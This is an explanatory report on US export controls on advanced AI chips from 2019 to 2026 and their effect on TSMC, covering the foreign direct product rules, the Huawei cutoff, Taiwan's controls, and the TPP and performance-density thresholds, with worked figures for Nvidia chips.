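# US Export Controls on Advanced Chips and Their Effect on TSMC, 2019 to 2026

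## TSMC, its customers and the US export control system

US export controls on advanced chips are federal rules on who outside the United States may obtain the most powerful computer processors, and for what use. Their main target is China. The first measures, from May 2019, targeted one Chinese company, Huawei, which makes phones, telecoms equipment and AI processors. Since October 2022 the controls have covered all of China. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the controls aim to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can put into frontier AI models, both military and civilian.

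Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of these processors at its factories in Taiwan. It was founded in 1987 as the first foundry, a company that only manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC sells no processors under its own name, and its customers own the designs.

### From a design to a data centre

At least four companies help make the H200, an AI processor from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia designs the chip in California and owns no factory. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, on silicon discs called wafers. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron as its memory suppliers. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package, also in Taiwan. Contract manufacturers do the final assembly and testing, including Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese,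 and Fabrinet, whose main factories are in Thailand.

The finished hardware goes into servers for data centres, which may be in Virginia, Japan or Malaysia. Nvidia often does not sell to the final user. Its direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, according to the *Business* section of its annual filing. A chip can therefore change hands several times after it leaves Taiwan, and US rules treat each step separately, as an export from the United States, a "reexport" from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a country.

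Many companies design chips and many assemble servers, but manufacturing is concentrated because a leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and few firms can run one. TSMC's customers include Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Broadcom and Qualcomm from the United States, MediaTek from Taiwan, and UNISOC and Allwinner from China. Until September 2020 they also included HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm. An American processor and its Chinese rival could thus be made on the same production lines. Washington therefore has two separate activities to control, the sale of finished American chips to China and the manufacture of Chinese designs in Taiwan. The second need not involve an American company.

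TSMC dominates contract chipmaking, but it does not make nearly all the world's chips, as *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (News Made Clear, 2026) points out. President Donald Trump had wrongly said on 4 December 2026 that it makes nearly 100% of them. The article cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint, which gave TSMC 75% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports an estimate of 72.5% for the second quarter from another research firm, TrendForce. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) reports from the same TrendForce data that Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%.

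These are shares of revenue, and they leave out companies such as Micron that make chips of their own design. The figure that matters most for export controls is TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips (chips that process information rather than store it), which the US Commerce Department put at more than 90% in April 2024. That estimate is over two and a half years old, but later market figures show no sign that a rival has caught up.

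### Nodes, memory and packaging

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. TSMC makes many identical dies on each wafer and then cuts them apart. A node is a generation of the manufacturing process, named in nanometres (nm), such as 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm. The names no longer correspond to the size of any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less electricity for each calculation. TSMC makes AI chips on nodes that are among its most advanced. 蘇 reported that in the second quarter of 2026, processors for AI servers kept TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines full, while 2 nm brought in its first revenue.

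A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. An AI model may consist of hundreds of billions of numbers, which the chip has to fetch from memory repeatedly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait. Its makers stack memory dies, run thousands of connections vertically through the stack, and place it right beside the processor. The H200 has essentially the same processor die as the older H100 but differs in its memory, which holds 141 gigabytes instead of 80 and transfers about 4.8 terabytes a second instead of 3.35.

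Ordinary circuit boards cannot carry that many connections, so the processor and its memory stacks sit on a thin layer with very fine wiring, and the whole assembly becomes one package. This is called advanced packaging. Nvidia uses TSMC's version, CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Packaging also helps chip designers get round a limit on die size. Chipmaking machines cannot expose a die much larger than about 860 square millimetres in a single exposure, so Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H200, join two large dies in one package.

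TSMC sends some of its dies to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test chips made by foundries. A Chinese firm with a good processor die still needs memory and packaging, so regulators can intervene at those two points as well. The US government began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. In *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes this step as closing potential loopholes. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule on customer checks, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which applies to both foundries and OSATs.

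### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. They belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods with possible military uses. BIS does not always write the rules itself. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its announcement of the latest rule, credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. (US government documents of late 2026 use "super intelligence" to mean AI.) The regulations can bind a factory in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rules, which apply US law to goods made abroad with US technology.

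An exporter starts by classifying the item against BIS's control list, where each entry has a code. Advanced computing chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. 3A090.a covers the most tightly controlled chips, 3A090.b less powerful ones and 3A090.c HBM. A processor's classification depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of calculating speed. The controls cover more than data-centre hardware. Nvidia counts the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, among the products covered by the October 2023 rules.

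Whether an exporter, such as a distributor shipping a large batch of H200s, needs a licence depends on the item's classification, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

- If the chips are going to China, the destination is enough to require a licence. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and most chip rules treat Macau in the same way.
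- If they are going to a Japanese company's data centre in Japan, for its own use, the distributor needs no licence.
- If the data centre in Japan belongs to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, the distributor needs one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026.
- If the owner is Japanese but will rent out a large volume of computing power to a Chinese company, the use triggers the requirement, provided the distributor knows of it. This test dates only from November 2026 and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

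The EAR defines "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does. The term includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid liability by declining to ask.

The Entity List also restricts recipients, but it names them individually. Organisations on this BIS list may not receive specified items without a licence, wherever they are. Huawei was added in May 2019. BIS announced 140 additions on 2 December 2024 alone, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). Some listings directly affect foundries. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. A foundry making chips for them needs a BIS licence before it may send them the chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced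 Chips*.

A listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It then suspended that extension for one year from 10 November 2025 (BIS, 2025).

Exporters can still make sales that are subject to a licence requirement if the transaction qualifies for a standing exception or BIS grants a licence. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy on each application, then approves it, approves it with conditions or refuses it. The likely outcome depends on the review policy attached to the requirement. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it, which comes close to a prohibition for most commercial sales. Under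 case-by-case review, the agencies weigh each sale on its facts.

BIS can move a product from one policy to the other without changing its classification. It did so in January 2026, easing the policy for chips of the H200's class bound for China. To qualify for the easier treatment, the exporter must certify, among other things, that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). In practice, this condition largely concerns capacity at TSMC's factories.

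Most of these requirements come from rules published in the Federal Register, which bind everybody. BIS usually issues its chip rules as interim final rules, which take effect at once while the public may still comment. The EAR also allow BIS to "inform" a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a given product or customer. The letter binds only that company, and BIS need not publish it or invite comments. Outsiders tend to learn of it from the company's financial disclosures or the press.

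The US government can impose a licence requirement quickly by letter, and this can be expensive for the recipient. In April 2025 it informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a processor designed to stay within the published limits. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* records a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that no longer had a market.

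A published rule can also remain in the regulations without being enforced. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. The rule had moved an older requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters to a different section of the EAR, so exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed too (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed in its May 2026 guidance that the requirement still applied.

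### Main measures, May 2019 to November 2026

Joe Biden was president from January 2021 to January 2025, between Donald Trump's two terms. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that the Biden administration announced both of its January 2025 rules only days before it left office. Trump's officials therefore had to decide what to do with them.

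| Date | President | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Trump | BIS puts Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List |
| May 2020 | Trump | Licence requirement for Huawei-designed chips made abroad with US technology |
| August 2020 | Trump | Extension to other firms' chips made abroad with US technology and bound for Huawei |
| December 2020 | Trump | BIS puts the Chinese foundry SMIC on the Entity List |
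| August 2022 | Biden | Letter to Nvidia: licence requirement for A100 and H100 sales to China |
| October 2022 | Biden | First general controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Biden | New performance thresholds, more countries and a headquarters test |
| November 2024 | Biden | Letter to TSMC: restrictions on AI chips at 7 nm or below for Chinese customers |
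| December 2024 | Biden | Controls on HBM; 140 additions to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | Biden | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of AI chips |
| January 2025 | Biden | Foundry due diligence rule: advanced-node chips presumed controlled |
| April 2025 | Trump | Letter to Nvidia: licence requirement for H20 sales to China |
| May 2025 | Trump | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
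| August 2025 | Trump | First licences for H20 sales to certain Chinese customers |
| September 2025 | Trump | Entity List restrictions extended to majority- and half-owned affiliates; suspended that November |
| January 2026 | Trump | Case-by-case review, with conditions, for H200-class chips bound for China |
| May 2026 | Trump | Guidance confirming the headquarters test |
| November 2026 | Trump | Controls on rented computing and five more countries; tighter foundry rule; AI Diffusion Rule rescinded |

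## How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

TSMC makes most of its chips outside the United States, but US export law still applies to many of them because TSMC uses American machines and software to make them. The legal basis is a group of foreign direct product rules (FDP rules) in section 734.9 of the EAR. US regulations have contained a rule of this kind since 1959, but until 2020 it covered little of what a commercial foundry produces.

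### The direct product test

An FDP rule determines whether a foreign-made item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within US jurisdiction. It does not determine whether the seller needs a licence, and many items within US jurisdiction do not require one.

To come within US jurisdiction, an item has to meet a condition about how it was made and another about what it is and where it is going. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* gives two ways of meeting the production condition:

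- The item is the "direct product", meaning the immediate product, of specified technology or software. A chip layout that an engineer draws with American design software is an example.
- The item comes from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of specified technology or software.

In practice, every advanced TSMC chip meets this condition because of the equipment used to make it, and disputes are about the other parts of the test. BIS defines a "major component" of a factory as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one machine is enough. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps, many of them on machines from the Californian companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Under the rules that matter most to TSMC, even a tool that Lam assembles in Malaysia counts if it is the product of the specified American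 technology.

Suppose that a company in Shanghai, which is on no US list, designs an AI processor and asks TSMC to make it.

1. TSMC makes the chip with American equipment, so the production condition is met.
2. The chip is powerful enough to fall under 3A090.
3. TSMC knows that the finished chips will go to China. They are therefore subject to the EAR.
4. Chips under 3A090 need a licence for China. TSMC must obtain one from BIS, or establish that a standing exception applies, before it ships. Otherwise it has to keep the chips.

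The Shanghai company may need a US licence even before production starts. To order a chip, it must send TSMC the layout, which TSMC uses to make masks, the patterned plates that transfer the circuit design onto the wafer. Since October 2022 the rules have also covered technology that a company headquartered in China develops for producing a mask, wafer or die. If the company's engineers designed a 3A090 chip with American software, it needs a US licence to send the layout from China to Taiwan.

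A foundry does not always know where a die will end up. BIS therefore provides a model certificate in which a supplier states that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to a covered destination. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not accept it as a company's only check.

### Huawei, 2019 to 2020

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, after US prosecutors had charged the company with bank fraud and with violating sanctions on Iran. The listing meant that suppliers needed a licence to send Huawei anything subject to the EAR. TSMC concluded that its chips were not subject to the EAR and kept shipping them.

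This reading of the regulations was sound. Foreign-made goods bound for China were subject to the EAR if controlled American content made up more than 25% of their value, but manufacturing equipment didn't count as content because no part of it ends up in the chip. The older national security FDP rule did consider how an item was made, but it covered only items that BIS controlled for national security reasons and that derived from a narrow class of American technology. Huawei's phone processors generally fell outside it. American chip companies therefore lost sales to Huawei, while its design arm, HiSilicon, could still design processors with American software and have TSMC make them on American machines.

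The Trump administration closed most of this gap with a new rule on 15 May 2020. The rule covered designs that Huawei or its listed affiliates produced with specified US software or technology. It also covered chips that a foreign factory made from Huawei's designs with specified US equipment. Foundries could still deliver chips already in production that day if they shipped them by 14 September.

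TSMC immediately stopped taking orders from Huawei. Its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors on 16 July that the company had accepted none since 15 May and did not plan to ship wafers to Huawei after 14 September. Huawei was then one of its largest customers. In August, Richard Yu, who ran Huawei's consumer business, said that production of its high-end Kirin phone processors would end in mid-September.

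The May rule depended on who had designed the chip. Huawei could buy a processor that MediaTek had designed for the general market, even if TSMC had made it on the same equipment. BIS removed the design condition on 17 August 2020 and listed 38 more Huawei affiliates. From then on, the rule applied to any product of the specified technology or equipment if Huawei was the buyer, intermediary or end user, or if the product would go into anything that Huawei made, bought or ordered. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, now had to apply for a US licence to supply Huawei.

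BIS still promised case-by-case review for items that could support only telecoms equipment below the 5G level, and Qualcomm obtained a licence for some 4G products that November. The rule also depended on suppliers knowing who their customer was, a weakness that Huawei later exploited through a front company. But the cut-off had shown that BIS could stop a foundry in Taiwan from serving a customer in China without acting against the foundry.

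### From one company to a class of chip

In February 2022 the Biden administration gathered the scattered foreign direct product (FDP) rules into section 734.9 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS (2022) explained that the new location made clear that the rules determine whether a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR. That October the administration added two more FDP rules and widened the one that the Trump administration had written for Huawei.

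The widened rule applied to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, which BIS marked with a "footnote 4" (Huawei and its affiliates carry a "footnote 1"). The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes this as the Huawei "playbook" applied to organisations that the US government linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2023, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported, BIS gave the same mark to the two Chinese chip developers it added to the list that month, Biren and Moore Threads, which both design AI processors.

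The new advanced computing rule was a larger change because it required a foundry to consider what a chip could do and whether it was going to China, even if the customer was not on the Entity List. Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that TSMC had suspended production of Biren's processors while it was still unclear whether they exceeded the new limits. The US added Biren to the Entity List a year later.

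A separate rule dealt with supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within about 1,180 cubic metres. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) A chip or other component comes under the rule, whatever its performance, if the supplier knows that it will go into such a machine in China.

In October 2023 BIS extended the advanced computing rule well beyond China, to countries such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and added the headquarters test. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out the position in August 2024. The rules most relevant to TSMC were these:

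| FDP rule | Foreign-made items covered | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Items controlled for national security reasons | Shipment to China or other countries of concern |
| Entity List, footnote 1 | Any item | Huawei or a marked affiliate is a party, or the item will go into something it makes, buys or orders |
| Entity List, footnote 4 | Any item | The same, for marked advanced computing organisations |
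| Advanced computing | Chips and computers under 3A090, 4A090 and related entries | Shipment to China or other covered countries; use in equipment for companies anywhere with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
| Supercomputer | Any item | Use in a supercomputer in China or Macau, or in its parts |

In all of them the item must also meet the production condition.

The next additions came in December 2024, when BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended US jurisdiction to certain foreign chipmaking machines because they contain chips made with American tools. Almost any modern machine contains such a chip, so this basis for jurisdiction is very broad. BIS limited it by exempting equipment from several countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted their own controls. Taiwan was not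 among them. The rule affected TSMC mainly by restricting its Chinese competitors, which need these machines to make advanced chips.

The last step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It extended the destination scope of the advanced computing rule worldwide, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion* (2025). A covered chip from TSMC was now subject to the EAR wherever it went.

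When the Trump administration rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it dropped the requirement of a licence for every country but kept the worldwide scope of the FDP rule, which Morrison Foerster call a major development. An H200 shipped from Taiwan to a Japanese company's data centre in Osaka usually needs no licence, but it remains within US jurisdiction. This matters for the new controls on rented computing. The Osaka data centre could rent the chip's computing power to a Chinese company without the chip ever going to China, and a rule that covered only chips bound for China or for Chinese companies could easily miss that rental.

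### Why TSMC complies

TSMC would find it very hard to operate without American suppliers. It needs their machines, spare parts, software updates and service engineers. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, supply much of the software its customers use to design chips. Even ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, builds the light sources for them in San Diego.

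Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory maker, lost this support after BIS put it on the Entity List in October 2018. American equipment companies withdrew their engineers from its factory, and its plans for mass production stalled. TSMC is far more important to the United States than Jinhua was, so it is hard to imagine BIS taking such a drastic measure against it. BIS's milder measures include civil penalties of up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also deny a company export privileges, which bars it from receiving American goods.

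TSMC's customers give it another reason to comply. North American companies supplied about 70% of its revenue in 2024, so no Chinese order could make up for losing their trust or the licences that some of their sales depend on. The US government has begun to put pressure on countries as well as companies. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips.

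The strength of the FDP rules depends on the American position in the supply chain, as Nagpal points out in *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)*. A foundry that could build an advanced production line without American technology would fall outside the production condition. TSMC cannot do this at present, but China is trying to, which is partly why BIS has put so much effort into controlling equipment.

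### The dispute over jurisdiction

When TSMC sells a chip to a Chinese designer, the seller, the buyer and the factory are all outside the United States. Countries normally claim authority over what happens on their territory and over their own nationals. Critics of the foreign direct product (FDP) rules argue that using American machines to make a chip meets neither condition, and that Washington is in effect legislating for Taiwan.

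America's allies also objected to the reach of US export controls abroad, well before the dispute with China. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, partly on the ground that the companies used American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality in international law. Reagan lifted the measures within months, so the legal question remained open.

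In *Export Controls on Advanced Technology*, Shi Ruowen and He Qisheng (2025), of Peking University Law School, treat US export controls as a challenge that calls for a Chinese response, and look to both American and Chinese law for ways to get companies off the Entity List. China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021 that let it forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustifiably extraterritorial. Companies that comply anyway may face claims for damages in Chinese courts. TSMC, which has factories in Shanghai and Nanjing, could in principle face contradictory orders from the US and China.

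The US government relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In its December 2024 rule, BIS argued that the act is meant partly to restrict products of American technology that could undermine US security. It added that the FDP rules apply only to specific combinations of items, destinations, users and uses, not to everything made with American tools. Supporters can also argue that nobody has to buy American equipment, and that buyers accept the conditions attached to it.

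The point about specific combinations addresses how broad the rules are, but critics are more concerned with whether they have a proper basis in international law, which even a narrow rule can lack. That point has also become weaker since the advanced computing rule began to apply worldwide. The argument from consent is better, but TSMC had bought many of its machines before May 2020, when the conditions for using them to serve Huawei changed, and it had no real alternative to some of them. American courts are unlikely to settle the matter, because the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies.

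China's position on such controls has shifted. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced licence requirements for some foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths or used Chinese rare earth technology, with a content threshold of only 0.1% of value. A month later it suspended them for a year as part of a truce with Washington. China can still object to the American rules as policy, but after writing similar ones it can hardly argue that such controls are unlawful in principle.

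### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan has its own export controls, but for most of the period they did not prohibit the same sales as the US rules. If they had, much of the difficulty over jurisdiction would have disappeared. The Foreign Trade Act requires permits for a list of sensitive goods called "strategic high-tech commodities". TSMC also needs government approval to invest in China, and Taiwan has kept the company's newest processes out of its factories there. Taiwanese courts punish the theft of chip technology severely. In April 2026, a court sentenced an engineer at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026).

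Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, six years after the United States blacklisted Huawei. Taiwanese companies have since needed their own government's permission to deal with either. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US".

The blacklist restricted named customers, which left a large gap. The Taipei Times reported in June 2026 that an unauthorised shipment of AI chips to China was not in itself a crime in Taiwan. Officials could warn a seller that it might be breaking American rules, but prosecutors had to find another offence under local law. Their first known detentions of suspected AI chip smugglers, in May 2026, were for falsifying documents, so a smuggler whose paperwork was in order would have been harder to charge. Investigators suspected that the detained group had already sent at least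 one batch of servers to Hong Kong through Japan.

Prosecutors have had stronger grounds in cases involving other kinds of chips. Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026) reports charges in October over military-grade chips from two American companies, allegedly bound for China. The case doesn't show how the law treats an ordinary AI server.

Taiwan was reluctant to restrict sales to China because a ban could hurt its chipmakers and server assemblers and was likely to provoke Beijing. The government had also had an uncomfortable experience using chip controls to apply diplomatic pressure. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's representative office there, then reversed the decision two days later.

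Trade negotiations with Washington changed Taiwan's approach to export controls. Under the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed in 2026, the United States cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, and Taiwan made commitments on investment and export controls. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones". Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that Taiwan plans to add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports. Smuggling them would then be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both.

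These penalties were not yet in force when the plan became public. On 4 November 2026, Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* still described alignment with the American FDP rule as a plan of the economy ministry. In June, officials were considering an American-style limit, based on processing power, on sales to all customers in China, but had not decided how much of US policy to adopt. If Taiwan enacts such a limit, its prosecutors will be able to charge smugglers under Taiwanese law for the export itself.

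## How a chip is judged too powerful to export

Both the US limit on processing power and the one Taiwan is considering need a number that exporters can calculate before they ship. Since October 2022, BIS has based the US number on a chip's specifications, mainly how many calculations it can do per second. The type of chip makes little difference, because 3A090 covers graphics processors, programmable chips and custom AI designs.

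Companies that want to sell chips to China, or have TSMC make them for Chinese customers, design the chips to stay within the limits BIS publishes. BIS replaced its first test after about a year because companies had done this so effectively.

### Speed and interconnect, October 2022

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip fell under 3A090 if it met both of these conditions:

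- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting all its inputs and outputs except traffic with volatile memory (the working memory that a processor reads while it runs).
- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each value the chip processes. Developers often train models with 16-bit numbers and run them with 8-bit ones, which are less precise but faster to process. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits can usually do about 600 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying either speed, in trillions, by its bit length gives 4,800, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting one speed over the other. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

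The interconnect condition mattered mainly for training. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow links spends much of its time waiting for data. Together, the two conditions covered chips suited to large clusters and left out gaming cards, which may calculate just as quickly but lack the fast links.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores 4,992 and can transfer 600 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently set both thresholds with that chip in mind. It also tried to anticipate some workarounds. The condition on transfer speed covered any chip that was "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes a second, so a software lock that the buyer could remove did not exempt a chip. The test also applied to wafers once their function was fixed, so TSMC could not avoid it by shipping them uncut.

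### The A800, the H800 and Biren

The rule controlled a chip only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the controls by making a chip that missed one. Interconnect speed was the easier one to reduce. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for China, an A100 with its link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and its calculating speed unchanged. Nvidia said that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. In 2023 it introduced the H800, an H100 with its link cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. This let Chinese companies buy a processor with about three times the calculating speed of the A100, the chip the rule was written to keep from them.

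The slower links did make training less efficient. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and, according to its December 2024 technical report, set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. Some of that overhead would arise on any large cluster, but few companies have engineers who could have written the communication software. Still, it is hard to argue that the slower links kept companies from training advanced models on the H800.

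For Chinese designers, the test determined whether TSMC could make their chips. Biren, whose production TSMC had suspended, had advertised its BR100 at 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a score of 16,384. The Financial Times reported in November 2022 that Biren had lowered the chip's stated transfer rate from 640 to 576 gigabytes a second. That 10% cut would have taken the chip outside the rule, even though its calculating speed was more than three times the permitted level. The revision became much less useful once Biren was on the Entity List, because the speed of its chips no longer mattered.

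### TPP and performance density, October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that chips its 2022 limits did not cover could train AI models almost as well as chips they did cover. It therefore rewrote 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and dropped the condition on interconnect transfer rate, as JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* also notes. BIS told one commenter in the same 2023 document that it had kept the transfer rate, but the new text of 3A090 does not include one. A limit of 150 gigabytes a second remains only in an entry for less powerful chips, which BIS controls for a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

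Total processing performance (TPP) replaced the old speed score. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the computation in a neural network. Chipmakers conventionally count each one as two operations, so the speed on a chip's data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS.

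The score now uses the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication. The 2022 version also counted the output, which could double the score of a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds up the results in 32 bits. As in 2022, BIS uses the chip's speed on "dense" calculations, in which no zeros are skipped. Many chips can skip some of the zeros, and their makers advertise the resulting speed, which is often twice as high.

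The other new variable, performance density, is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. TSMC has used them since its 16 nm node. Dies with older, planar transistors don't count, so a designer cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap older dies to the package.

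A chip belongs to one of the two controlled classes if it satisfies any row of this table:

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

BIS added performance density to stop buyers from replacing a restricted chip with a larger number of small ones. If a designer divided an H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of just under 2,000, far below 4,800. But each would keep the H100's density of about 19, so all eight would fall under 3A090.a. Ten equal chips would escape both classes, because each would have a TPP of about 1,580 and neither class applies below 1,600. BIS presumably accepted this gap because connections between ten packages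 are much slower than those inside one die.

The density thresholds also mean that, in practice, a data-centre chip on a single die must have a TPP below 2,400 to avoid control. At 2,400 or more, a chip avoids control only if its density is below 1.6, which requires over 1,500 square millimetres of advanced silicon. The maximum for a single die is about 860 square millimetres.

The rules are looser for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, which fall under 3A090 only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, at about 4,700. A new exception also let sellers ship gaming chips above that threshold and data-centre chips in 3A090.b. For shipments to China, they had to notify BIS first, and the agencies had 25 days to object. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described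 the notification requirement as covering chips just below the restricted threshold.

A controlled chip remains controlled inside a larger machine. One commenter asked BIS to exempt computers with only a single 3A090 chip, and BIS refused because exporters could use such an exemption to get around the rule. But the control on computers applies only to general-purpose ones, so a DNA sequencer containing a powerful chip does not count as a controlled computer.

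### Worked values for Nvidia's chips

The following table applies the 2023 formula to the server versions of Nvidia's chips. Speeds are for dense 16-bit calculations, and the last two columns give the result for a sale to China. The H20 and H200 came out after October 2023, so their 2022 results are hypothetical. Nvidia published most of the specifications, but those for the H20 come from trade press reports.

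| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Bit length | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Link (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | 3A090.a |
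| H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and its TPP is only 32 points below the 2,400 line. It has the same large die as the H100 but about 85% less calculating speed. The density limit gave Nvidia a reason to keep the large die, because the same performance on a die half the size would have a density of 5.8 and put the chip in 3A090.b. Since the dies are the same size, an H20 takes up as much of a TSMC wafer as an H100.

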